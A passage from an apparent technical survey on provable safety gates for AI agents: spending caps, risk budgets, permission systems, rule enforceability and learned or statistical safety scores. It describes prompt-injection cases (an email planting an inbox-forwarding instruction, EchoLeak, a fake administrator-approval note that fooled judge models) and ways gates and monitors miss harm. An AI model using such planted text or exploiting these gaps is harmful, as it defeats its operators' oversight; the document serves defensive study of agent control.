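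All of these proofs depend on someone describing the tools correctly. *Agenra* (2026), another gate that uses Lean, lists what its proofs assume, including that each tool behaves as declared, that content scanners judge correctly and that there are no hidden effects. Suppose the invoice agent updates a supplier's record, and the accounting software automatically emails the new bank details to everyone on an old mailing list. If the tool's description mentions only the record, Lean will accept a proof that the update reveals nothing to outsiders.

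## Using permissions and spending totals as the state

The accounting software in the last example could email the new bank details because its actions don't pass through the gate. An engineer can avoid this problem by building the state only from variables that the gate itself changes, such as the agent's permissions and the total it has spent.

For a spending cap, let c be the cap, x the amount spent so far and p the price of the payment that the agent proposes. The barrier function is the money left,

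h = c − x,

and the gate allows the payment only if p is at most h. It then adds p to x, so the new value of h is h − p, which is never negative. If h starts at or above zero, it stays there however many payments the agent proposes.

This proof needs no logs or list of what each tool might do. It also assumes nothing about the agent's honesty or skill, or about what suppliers, colleagues and attackers do, because none of them can change x. Baheri and Wei's certificate needed an end date whenever a permitted call might cause harm, but the spending certificate holds indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to permissions, such as the right to delete files, if only the gate can grant them.

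The proof requires every payment to go through the gate, which security engineers call complete mediation. If the agent finds a company credit card number in an old email and uses it on a website, x does not include that payment. The amount must also be known and final when the gate checks it, and often it is not.

### Commitments and late payments

Suppose the cap is $1,000, the agent has spent $700, and it signs up for a service that costs $60 a month. The gate compares $60 with the remaining $300 and allows the payment. After that, the supplier takes $60 every month without going through the gate. The fifth charge brings the total to $1,000, and the sixth brings it to $1,060. Even if the gate refuses every new payment before the sixth charge, the total will still exceed the cap, so the state is outside the viability kernel unless someone can cancel the subscription. A prepaid card that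 declines the sixth charge would keep the payments under the cap, but the company might still owe the supplier $60.

The state therefore has to include commitments. Let r be the amount that the agent has committed but not yet paid, and let

h = c − x − r.

A twelve-month contract at $60 a month would add $720 to r, so the gate refuses it. A four-month contract adds $240 and leaves $60. When a charge falls due, $60 moves from r to x and h stays the same. No finite reserve covers a subscription without an end date. The gate can allow one only if it can cancel the subscription, and it must reserve the most the supplier can charge before the cancellation takes effect.

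The framework in *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives each agent a budget for several resources and checks it between actions. Because some services reveal their price only after use, a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows what it cost, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Their system reserves the highest possible charge in advance and requires the payment gateway to enforce that maximum. If a service cannot guarantee a maximum, they offer no hard limit on spending for that service.

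Lost messages cause a less obvious failure, which Zhu and Wang illustrate with a budget of two payments. A coordinator allows workers A and B one payment each, and B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the pool, and B uses it to make a second payment. Then A's payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget of two, although each of the coordinator's decisions looked reasonable at the time.

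Waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve this, because the coordinator can't distinguish a failed payment from one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until the gateway supplies a receipt or proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can. If neither arrives, the money stays reserved forever. They prove that the total stays within the budget, assuming complete mediation and a gateway that reports truthfully. They also checked small cases exhaustively and ran a two-process test in which they deliberately crashed the processes. These checks caught an intentionally faulty version that refunded money after a timeout.

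### Dividing a budget among agents

If an agent with a $1,000 cap creates ten sub-agents and gives each a copy of the cap, they can spend $10,000 while h stays nonnegative at every gate. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns of this general kind from 21 agent frameworks. A single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before an operator notices. As a remedy, Khan writes the budget as an object in the programming language Rust, so that the compiler rejects any program that copies the budget, spends it twice or uses it after passing it on.

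Unlike most permissions, a budget has to be divided among sub-agents rather than copied. If ten sub-agents each get a copy of the right to read a folder, none of them can do anything that the parent could not. If they each get a copy of the parent's last $100, they can together spend $1,000. The sub-agents' shares and whatever the parent keeps must add up to no more than the parent had. *Agent Contracts* makes this a conservation law and reports no violations in its multi-agent tests.

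Dividing the budget equally is safe but wasteful. With $100 each, a sub-agent that needs $150 can't finish its task even if the other nine spend nothing. Letting sub-agents draw on a shared balance avoids the waste, but works only while they are in contact. If two of them lose contact and both last saw a balance of $100, each may spend the full $100. Zhu and Wang show that no protocol can let two sides that are cut off from each other keep spending an undivided amount without risking an overspend. The parent has to divide the money before the sub-agents lose contact, and a sub-agent that runs out may have to wait until contact is restored.

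Budgets can also grow by mistake when branches of work rejoin. Suppose two sub-agents send their results to a reviewer, each with a reference to the same $100. A program that adds the two amounts would credit the reviewer with $200. Zhu and Wang prevent this by recording where each unit of the budget came from and merging only amounts that do not overlap.

An engineer can give a permission the same property by making it valid for only one action. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) issue grants that name the exact action, such as a transfer of a certain amount to a certain account, and expire after one use. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. The test ran in the memory of a single program, so it doesn't cover lost messages between computers.

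### Budgets of risk

A parent can also divide a probability among its sub-agents. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang (2026) considers an agent that creates sub-agents, which create their own, and so on. Most of them work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot cause the specified harm. The risk budget is charged only when the gate authorizes one of them to do something irreversible, such as deploying new code.

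Suppose the whole tree of agents has a risk budget of 5%. Before each grant of authority, the gate needs an upper bound a on the probability that the grant leads to harm, given everything known at that moment. If a is larger than the remaining budget R, the gate refuses the grant. Otherwise, it deducts a from R and allows the grant. The probability of any harm in the tree is then at most 5%. This holds even if the sub-agents' failures are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

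The remaining budget also gives a supermartingale certificate. Let B equal R until harm occurs and 1 afterwards. If the true probability of harm from a grant is q, which is at most a, the expected value of B after the grant is at most

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (R − a) ≤ q + R − a ≤ R.

The bound holds indefinitely because the budget caps the total risk. At 1% per grant, a 5% budget allows five grants, and after that the agents can work only in the sandbox.

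Finding a valid a is difficult, and Molly Wang gives a simple example of how it can go wrong. Half of the sub-agents carry no risk and half carry a risk of 2%, so a monitor that rates them all at 1% is correct on average. But the parent may tend to grant authority to the risky half, perhaps because they handle the difficult parts of the task. Five grants to risky sub-agents would then use up the 5% budget, but the real risk would be 9.6% if the failures are independent. The bound must account for why the parent chose this sub-agent, and the theorem gives no method for finding one that does.

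It also matters when the gate charges the budget. If it charged 1% for each sub-agent at creation, a 5% budget would allow only five. In a simulation where the parent creates several candidates and gives authority to the best one, charging when authority is granted made it worthwhile to create fourteen, and the net value of the result rose by about 6%. The simulation used invented numbers and assumed that the sandbox works.

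Molly Wang also calculates what happens without a budget. Suppose each agent with authority passes it to 1.4 others on average and independently causes harm with probability 0.5%. The chance of harm somewhere in the resulting tree of agents is about 52%. Making each agent 500 times safer lowers this only to 51%, because the tree has a 51% chance of growing forever, in which case harm is certain. If the probability of harm per agent stays at 0.5% but each agent passes authority to only 0.6 others on average, the chance of harm is 1.2%. Limiting how far authority spreads can therefore matter much more than making individual agents safer.

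### Whether a permission can leak

A gate that grants permissions has to follow rules about who may give which rights to whom, and rules that look harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Computer scientists describe such systems with an access matrix, which has a row for each user or agent and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that user or agent has over that resource.

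| | Payroll folder | Shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel agent | own, read | read, write |
| Invoice agent | none | read |

Commands change the matrix if certain rights are already in it. Suppose the engineer forbids the personnel agent from sharing the payroll folder, but lets it create helpers that inherit its rights. Another command lets any helper share a folder it owns. The personnel agent can then create a helper, which can give the invoice agent the right to read the payroll folder. The engineer wants a program that takes any matrix and any set of commands and reports whether a given right can ever reach a cell where it does not belong.

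Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no such program exists. The problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a computer. Newly created rows and columns serve as memory, rights in the cells record what the memory contains, and the commands carry out the steps of a program. The right leaks if and only if the simulated program halts, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

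Some restrictions make the problem decidable. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that it is decidable if each command makes only one elementary change, such as adding one right or creating one row. It is also decidable if no new agents or resources can be created, because the matrix then has finitely many possible contents and a program can search them all, though the search may take impractically long. Forbidding only the removal of rights does not make it decidable in general. For one fixed set of commands, known as the take-grant model, Jones, Lipton and Snyder found an algorithm in 1976 whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the system.

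An agent that creates sub-agents needs the creation command. The engineer can keep the matrix finite by limiting how many agents and resources may exist at once.

A gate can protect the payroll folder despite the theorem. Before each command, it can compute the new matrix and refuse the command if the invoice agent would gain the right to read that folder. This check is quick and works for any set of commands. The engineer only lacks a general way to tell in advance whether the commands would be safe without the gate.

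### Permissions that follow the task

A company that fixes its agent's permissions in advance has to allow everything that any task might need. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) instead gives the agent a new set of permissions for each task. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. A gate then checks each call and blocks it unless a rule allows it.

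In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The agent finds that Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the language model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. When the agent learns the name of the account, the model limits posts to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The rules do not allow the agent to send email, so the gate blocks the call.

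The planted instruction could also fool the language model that writes the rules. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. Before new rules P′ take effect, a program called a solver checks whether A(P′) is contained in A(P). If it is, the change takes effect automatically. If the new rules would allow any additional call, someone has to approve them. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore shrink but never grow. This is an invariance property like that of the spending total, and it holds even if an attacker controls the model that proposes the rules.

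Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. But the invariance property cannot explain this result, because the test approved every request for additional permissions. The improvement must come from how well the rules written by GPT-4o matched what each task required. The first set of rules, written before GPT-4o received any untrusted text, alone reduced the share of successful attacks to 2.5%.

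In real use, a person could review the requests, which made up 6% of the updates on AgentDojo. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in tool results may cause Progent to relax its rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the reviewer still has to recognize malicious requests.

The rules also check each call separately. A rule that allows payments of up to $100 allows fifty such payments unless a later update tightens it. To limit the total, the gate has to keep a record of what it has already allowed.

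### Which rules a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate with memory can enforce without ever letting a violation through or interfering with an agent that follows the rule. Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation becomes definite at a particular action and the gate can recognize that action from the history and the facts it can look up. A spending cap qualifies, because some payment is the first to take the total over the cap. So does a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

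A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment must eventually receive a confirmation". If the gate blocks a payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to get the confirmation. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. The rule is never definitely broken, because the confirmation could still arrive later. The company could instead require the confirmation before the payment, or forbid a second payment until someone has confirmed the first, and a gate can enforce either of these rules.

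The general proof follows the same reasoning. If a rule has no definite moment of violation, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though the agent could still comply after any finite number of those actions. The gate must allow each action because the agent may still comply, so it allows the whole sequence. For rules that do have such a moment, the gate tracks the history and refuses exactly the actions that would break the rule.

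Ray also makes the safe-stop assumption, that refusing an action has no effect on the outside world. The monthly subscription violates this assumption because the supplier keeps charging while the gate refuses every action. The theorem therefore applies to the cap only once the gate counts commitments.

Before using a rule, an engineer may also want to check whether it can ever block anything, since a rule that never does probably contains a mistake. Ray shows that this question is undecidable for rules that use two counters they can increment, decrement and test for zero, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. The proof of the access-matrix theorem, a separate result, uses a similar simulation.

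Caps and withdrawn permissions avoid this problem because their counters only go up, the rule compares each counter only with fixed numbers, and one recipient's counter never affects another's. With a cap of $1,000 per recipient, counted in whole dollars, the checking program can treat all totals above $1,000 as the same. It then has only 1,002 values to consider, and it needs to examine only one recipient because the others behave identically. A withdrawn permission needs only one yes-or-no value. Ray proves that the memory needed for such checks grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the time may grow much faster.

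Ray's theorem also covers daily caps if the gate has a clock that the agent cannot change, because the gate can then start a new counter each day instead of resetting the old one. The theorem does not cover refunds, which make a total go down, or rules that compare two totals, such as "spend no more on advertising than on repairs". A gate can still enforce rules in both cases, but the theorem does not guarantee that a program can check them in advance.

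If a rule, such as one about personal data, needs a fallible judge, the gate can offer only a statistical guarantee. Ray uses examples of known violations to set the judge's threshold so that the average chance of an unsafe run stays below a chosen limit. This assumes that future violations resemble the examples, and it requires many examples. With about 17 example violations and a limit of 5%, the method set all 23 judges in the study to block everything. At a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

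Attackers can also influence a judge through the text it reads. Ray added a short note to each violation, claiming that an administrator had approved it in advance. For eight of eleven judges, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The same note would not affect a spending cap, because the gate calculates the total without reading any text.

### How agents respond to being blocked

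Blocking an agent's action may lead it to do something it wouldn't otherwise do, so logs from runs without a gate can predict poorly what happens in runs with one. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems. Suppose the first payment each system proposes has a 10% chance of breaking the rules, and the judge can't tell when it does. If the gate allows that payment, both systems go on to make a harmless second one, so their logs look the same. If the gate blocks it, the first system proposes something harmless, but the second proposes another payment with a 10% chance of breaking the rules.

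If the company accepts no risk at all, the gate must block the first payment in both systems, and in the second system it must block the next payment as well. The second system therefore loses twice as many harmless payments on average. The company cannot tell which system it has from logs of ungated runs, no matter how many it collects.

This means the company can't use old logs to predict how much work the agent will finish, or how often a blocked agent will turn to a harmful action that the gate permits. The certificate for a spending cap is unaffected, since it holds whatever the agent proposes next.

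Ray also ran a small agent on AgentDojo with two different judges inside the gate, for 949 runs in each condition.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Lenient (7-billion-parameter judge) | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Strict (3-billion-parameter judge) | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, which made up more than half of the runs, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. Across all tasks, the lenient gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

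To check whether the gate changed the agent's behaviour, Ray compared 389 pairs of runs with the same task and the same attack. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the ungated run and five only in the gated one. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking a call can lead the agent into an attack that it would otherwise have avoided. That is plausible, but chance may explain some of these cases, since two sets of ungated runs on the same 389 combinations also differed, with 45 successful attacks in the first and 38 in the second.

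### Harm within the permissions

Every certificate in this section limits what an agent may do, but an agent can harm people while staying within those limits. In the access matrix above, the personnel agent may read the payroll folder and write to the shared folder. If it copies the salaries into the shared folder, the invoice agent can read them. The copying adds no rights to the matrix, so a gate that checks only the matrix would allow it.

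*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real flaw, EchoLeak, which Microsoft has since fixed. Researchers found that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An assistant has to read a user's emails and files to be useful, so removing its permission to read them would not have been a practical fix.

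An agent can deceive people with even fewer permissions. If it may email suppliers, it can tell one of them that a rival has offered a lower price when no rival has. Attackers can also exploit the choices that the rules leave open. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop an attack that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, because the agent is permitted to buy any of the products on offer. In the system of Wu and colleagues, a valid grant also doesn't establish that the user wanted the action, that the evidence behind it is true or that the result will be good.

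A cap can still limit the total harm without telling good actions from bad ones, provided that each unit the gate counts can do only a limited amount of harm. This works well for payments. The fraudster who sent the invoice agent false bank details received $18,000, but a $1,000 cap would have limited him to $1,000. The certificate would hold even if he had completely fooled the agent.

The same cap would also have stopped the agent from paying the genuine invoice. A company that wants its agent to pay invoices of $18,000 needs a cap at least that high, and a fraudster can then take that much. The company could reduce the problem by setting separate caps, such as $18,000 for accounts it has paid before and $500 for new ones, provided that the agent can't change which account belongs to which supplier.

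For other harms, the protection depends on what the gate counts. A limit of 20 emails a day restricts how many people the agent can deceive, but a single email can contain the details of every customer. The gate can count the customer records the agent reads instead. If it stops the agent after 50 records, the agent cannot disclose any others, whatever it writes and whoever is directing it. No comparable count exists for false statements. If the agent emailed a hospital with instructions to ignore a drug recall, the gate would count one email, even though it could do more harm than thousands of misleading advertisements.

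## Safety scores learned or estimated from outcomes

When a gate cannot count harm, an engineer might use a score that estimates how close the agent is to causing harm. A program can learn this score from past or simulated outcomes, so nobody has to write down the dynamics.

A score that falls as danger approaches is a barrier function only if it is negative in every failure state and the gate has an action, in every state where the score is zero or higher, that is certain to keep it at zero or higher. A certificate needs a proof of both conditions for every state it covers.

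Tests alone can't establish this unless they cover every state, because a single exception breaks the induction. Suppose a score predicts the outcome correctly in 999 of 1,000 test cases but rates one state as safe when failure is already unavoidable. The score probably works well in situations like the tested ones. But an agent may reach that state far more often than the testers did, especially if someone is trying to lead it there.

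### A cart that can no longer be saved

Pandya and colleagues train a gate called ReGuard to detect when an agent can still recover. Their margin ℓ(s) measures how far the world state s is from failure, and a negative margin means failure has occurred. For a shopping agent with a $50 budget, the margin is the budget minus the cart total. They judge success at checkout, so the cart may be over budget until then.

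ReGuard estimates the best margin that the agent can still secure:

V(z) = max over policies π of ( min over future steps t of ℓ(s_t) ).

z is a numerical encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions, which are all text. The minimum is the margin at the point in a run where the agent comes closest to failure. The maximum is over every way the agent could behave from now on, so a negative V means the agent will fail whatever it does. In the shop, only the margin at checkout matters.

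In one test, the cart holds seven items worth $469.89, and the agent can remove at most five. Without a gate, the language model Llama-3.1-8B chose the removals below. The last two columns are calculated from the prices.

| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
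| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −$0.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

The third removal makes failure unavoidable, because the two cheapest remaining items together cost 99 cents too much. The agent still seems to be making progress, since the cart total falls with every removal. ReGuard started from the same cart and finished at $40.94.

To calculate V without examining every possible future, Pandya and colleagues relate each state to the next:

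V(z) = max over actions a of min{ ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)] }.

The next state of the world is s′, its encoding is z′, and E is the average over possible outcomes. If each action has a single known result and V satisfies the equation exactly, V is a barrier function. Whenever V is zero or higher, some action keeps both the next margin and the next V at zero or higher, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. The states where V is zero or higher then form the viability kernel.

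When outcomes are uncertain, averaging them can hide a serious risk. Suppose the invoice agent schedules a payment that nobody can cancel. There is a 95% chance that the account is genuine and the company's lowest future margin will be $2,000, and a 5% chance that the account belongs to a fraudster and the margin will fall to −$18,000. The average is 0.95 × 2,000 − 0.05 × 18,000 = $1,000, so the payment looks safe if the current margin is also positive. A supermartingale certificate avoids this problem because its function is never negative, so a likely good outcome cannot cancel out an unlikely disaster.

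### Training the score

For each proposed action, ReGuard estimates Q(z, a), the quantity inside the maximum. If Q is above zero, ReGuard allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes an action from a recovery policy that favours high values of Q. This lets it steer a moving car, which a gate that only refuses actions cannot do.

The estimate comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that Pandya and colleagues fine-tune by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in a simulator. Repeated updates based on the equation above need not settle on one answer, so they train with a discounted version:

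Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }.

With γ at 0.99, each update gives the next state's margin a weight of 1%, even if a crash is certain to follow. Suppose a car will stay a metre clear of every obstacle for k steps and then unavoidably hit one, with a margin of −0.5 metres. The exact V is −0.5, but the discounted score is 1 − 1.5 × 0.99^k, which is positive if k is 41 or more. If the car only clips the obstacle, with a margin of −0.05 metres, the score is positive if k is 5 or more. So even a score trained perfectly on this equation can rate states as safe when failure is unavoidable.

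### ReGuard's results

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two fixed obstacles. The language model reads a description of the car's position, heading and surroundings, and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

| What steers the car | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
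| Policy with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard comes fairly close to the policy with access to the true state and does much better than the one trained on a language model's judgements. This supports training on what actually happened to the car. Some of the failures may have been unavoidable from the start.

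More worryingly, Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard's score overestimates how well its recovery policy works. They checked whether the policy could still avoid failure after each proposed action. When it could, the score correctly rated the action as safe 99% of the time. When it could not, the score flagged the action only 56% of the time (the true-negative rate). The gate would therefore have allowed 44% of the actions from which the recovery policy then failed.

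ReGuard also protected three other language models when used as a gate, without being retrained. It had a higher success rate than a gate trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. The one-step gate had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car can't do. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because it was often too late to steer away by the time the gate detected a crash one step ahead.

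In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight starting carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o without any special training. Llama-3.2-1B, the model that ReGuard fine-tunes, kept five within budget. Eight carts are too few for a strong comparison. Even if we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for ReGuard's success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%.

The third test more closely resembles a setting where an agent affects people, though another language model plays the human driver. ReGuard writes a sentence of advice, and the simulated driver decides how to steer. The driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs without ReGuard and in 64.2% when ReGuard gave advice at moments it classified as dangerous. A second simulated driver, which follows advice only if it sounds urgent, improved from 26.4% to 41.6% but still failed in 57.1% of runs with ReGuard.

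ReGuard's prompt in this test contained the correct steering action, so ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to take it. In the published examples, it told the first driver that a left turn leads towards the goal, and it warned the second of danger and wrote "RIGHT" in capitals. The margin measures only the distance to obstacles and road edges, so training could also reward a false warning that made the driver turn in time.

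### What ReGuard would need for a certificate

The remaining failures would be compatible with a certificate if their probability had a proven upper limit. Pandya and colleagues give no such limit, and they do not prove that ReGuard's score meets the step condition. More runs would give a more precise estimate of ReGuard's average failure rate, but only for those starting states in that simulator.

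A learned score can still be a candidate barrier function that a separate program checks. In the driving test, the car's state is three numbers, and Pandya and colleagues give exact equations for its motion. An engineer could therefore try to verify the score over all positions and headings, or compute the viability kernel directly. The shop is even easier, because a gate can add up the cheapest items that the agent will be unable to remove and compare the sum with $50. This rule keeps the cart within budget whenever that is possible, and it needs no training.

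Real agents rarely work in such simple environments, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks lack reliable simulators. A company also can't train the invoice agent on thousands of real payments to fraudsters. If the company uses a language model to play the suppliers, ReGuard learns which actions are safe with the simulated suppliers, and those actions may not be safe with real ones. ReGuard is most useful when a simulator is accurate but has too many states for an exact calculation.

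### An index that forecasts failure

An engineer without a simulator could instead monitor an agent's behaviour and extrapolate. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose this for agents that stay within their permissions but gradually start behaving differently. Their Agent Viability Framework combines three distances from failure into an index:

VI = 0.5 d₁ + 0.3 d₂ + 0.2 d₃.

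Each distance in the index is 1 minus the ratio of a measured value to its limit, with a minimum of −1. The distance is 1 when the measured value is zero and negative when the value exceeds its limit.

- For d₁, the measured value is how much the agent's recent tool calls and transaction outcomes differ from its normal pattern.
- For d₂, it is the largest gap between one group of customers and the rest in how often the gate blocks requests, with a limit of 25 percentage points.
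- For d₃, it is the instability of a program that adjusts the gate's thresholds.

To forecast when the agent will leave the safe set, the framework fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the slope b is negative, the predicted time left is

t* = −VI / b.

Marín and Chaudhary illustrate this with an agent that assesses loan applications and blocks a minority group more and more often. After 300 applications, the gap between groups is 15.6 points, the index is 0.760 and its slope is −0.000624 per application. Extrapolating that slope gives a predicted failure after 1,219 more applications, but the gap reaches its 25-point limit after about 181 more. At application 500 the index is still about 0.63, because the agent's other two distances are high. Even if d₂, the distance for the gap, fell to its minimum of −1, the index would be about 0.35.

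The index therefore fails the first condition for a barrier function, that it must be negative in every failure state. Marín and Chaudhary recognize this and classify the agent as outside the safe set as soon as it exceeds any single limit. They also suggest forecasting each distance separately, which would give the correct answer of 181 here. Under their assumptions, the combined forecast never predicts an exit earlier than the true one. They call this conservative, but a late warning is more dangerous than an early one.

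The index can also miss harm entirely. In the second example, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account to avoid a rule that transfers of $5,000 need a second approval. The index stays at about 0.91 throughout. A separate rule on sequences of transfers blocks the fifth, but only after the first four have moved $19,200.

### Controls that may only tighten

When the index falls below 0.3, the forecast exit is too close or the agent exceeds a limit, a program called the Autopilot makes the gate stricter. If u is the current list of thresholds, the Autopilot may choose only from

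{u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {STOP},

where a lower threshold is stricter. The rule prevents an attacker from tricking the Autopilot into raising a limit so that a drifting agent looks healthy. Its cost is that the Autopilot can't correct a gate that has become too strict. A person can relax the thresholds, and so can the program that adjusts them from experience. In the loan example, that program is what causes the bias, so restricting the Autopilot does not make every automatic change safe.

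Tightening doesn't directly move the agent away from failure. Suppose the agent's behaviour differs from normal by 0.05 on the framework's scale and the limit is 0.085, so the distance is 0.41. Lowering the limit to 0.06 reduces the distance to 0.17, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The stricter gate helps only if the additional blocking brings that behaviour back to normal.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel under the tightening rule is never empty. Their proof counts stopped states as viable and always permits STOP, so the theorem holds even if the Autopilot stops every agent at the edge of the safe set. Stopping protects people only if it is harmless and comes in time. To show that an agent can keep working inside its limits, they would need to prove that tightening works faster than behaviour drifts. They state this as an assumption and leave testing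 it to later work.

They report no quantitative evaluation of the framework either. The loan and transfer examples apply the equations to assumed numbers, so they show how the method is supposed to work but don't measure its detection or false-alarm rates.

### Barriers fitted to sampled runs

Statistics can put a limit on the probability of failure, which neither ReGuard nor the index does. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, run a fixed policy many times and label each run safe or unsafe. A neural network compresses each image of the scene into a list of numbers z from which it can approximately redraw the image. They then fit a barrier B(z) = w·z + c, which divides the encoded states with a straight boundary.

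They fit a strict barrier and a looser one, then give the policy extra training aimed at the states between them. They tested this in simulation on balancing a pole on a cart and walking with a four-legged robot. With 1,000 sampled runs, the bounds on the probability of breaking the safety rules narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18% for the walking policy and from 21–48% to 10–15% for the pole-balancing policy.

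Prashant and Easwaran set the permitted chance of a wrong bound to 0.1%. If they repeatedly drew 1,000 new runs of the same policy and recalculated the bound, at most about one batch in 1,000 should give a wrong one. The 99.9% confidence therefore applies to the bound, which can still allow a violation probability of 18%. It does not mean that 99.9% of states are safe. Some states inside the barrier may even make failure certain if the policy rarely visits them, because the method checks the step condition only on transitions in the sampled runs.

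The formula for the bounds also seems too optimistic. If the barrier has two adjustable numbers, the fewest possible, and none of 1,000 runs is unsafe, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.47% on the violation probability. The theorem from which Prashant and Easwaran derive the formula supports only a weaker bound of about 0.92%.

Encoding the images may lose information too. A network given one image at a time can't estimate how fast the pole is falling, however many runs it is trained on.

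Prashant and Easwaran assume that runs in deployment resemble the sampled runs, and they call this assumption trivial. It is reasonable for a policy that stays in the same simulator, but for the invoice agent it would fail whenever the company changed the model or fraudsters changed their emails. Unlike Baheri and Wei's bound, the sampled barrier covers only the policy that produced the runs. If the company used the barrier in a gate to block actions, the agent and gate together would follow a new policy, which the company would have to certify with new runs.

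## Certificates that hold for every environment within stated limits

A bound from sampled runs assumes that the future will resemble the sample, so it stops applying when fraudsters change their emails. Control theory has an older method for handling unpredictable influences, in which the engineer states limits on the influence and proves that the system stays safe whatever happens within those limits.

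For the car approaching a wall, the engineer can assume that the road always allows braking of at least 4 metres per second every second. The safe set then contains every state with d at least v²/8. A controller that brakes fully at the edge of this set stops in time on any road that meets this assumption, even if the grip changes during braking.

To state this in general, let x be the state, u the action and w the disturbance, which may be anything in a set W. The next state is f(x, u, w). A set S that contains no failure states is robust controlled invariant if

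for every x in S, there is a permitted action u such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W.

*Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) uses this notion for systems in which f is linear, and draws on a literature that *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys. The order of the phrases in the definition means that the controller has to choose u before it knows w, so one action must work against every disturbance that could follow.

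According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a controller can guarantee its constraints for all time if and only if the state lies in a robust controlled invariant set within those constraints. The "if" direction follows by the usual induction. For the "only if" direction, consider all the states from which some strategy avoids failure forever against every disturbance. The first action of that strategy must lead to another such state for every disturbance w, so these states form a robust controlled invariant set. If an engineer can prove that no such set exists, then no gate can guarantee the constraints for all time.

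The limits on w are essential. *Polytopic Invariant Set Synthesis* (Malyuta, Janak and Açıkmeşe, 2018) points out that such guarantees are impossible in general if the disturbance can be arbitrarily large.

### A review backlog

Suppose a company's agent sends doubtful payments to human reviewers, who clear 40 cases a day in order of arrival. The gate can limit how many cases the agent sends, but not how many the reviewers receive from customers and other companies. The specified harm is a backlog of more than 120 cases at the end of a day, because some cases would then wait more than three days.

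Let b be the backlog in the morning, u the number of cases the gate admits from the agent and w the number from outside. The backlog in the evening is

b⁺ = max(0, b + u + w − 40).

If at most 35 cases a day arrive from outside, the gate can admit up to 125 − b cases from the agent. The evening backlog is then at most b + (125 − b) + 35 − 40 = 120. On a morning with 120 cases waiting, the gate can still admit five more. The barrier function is h = 120 − b, and the certificate holds indefinitely. The same argument works for any other backlog limit, including zero.

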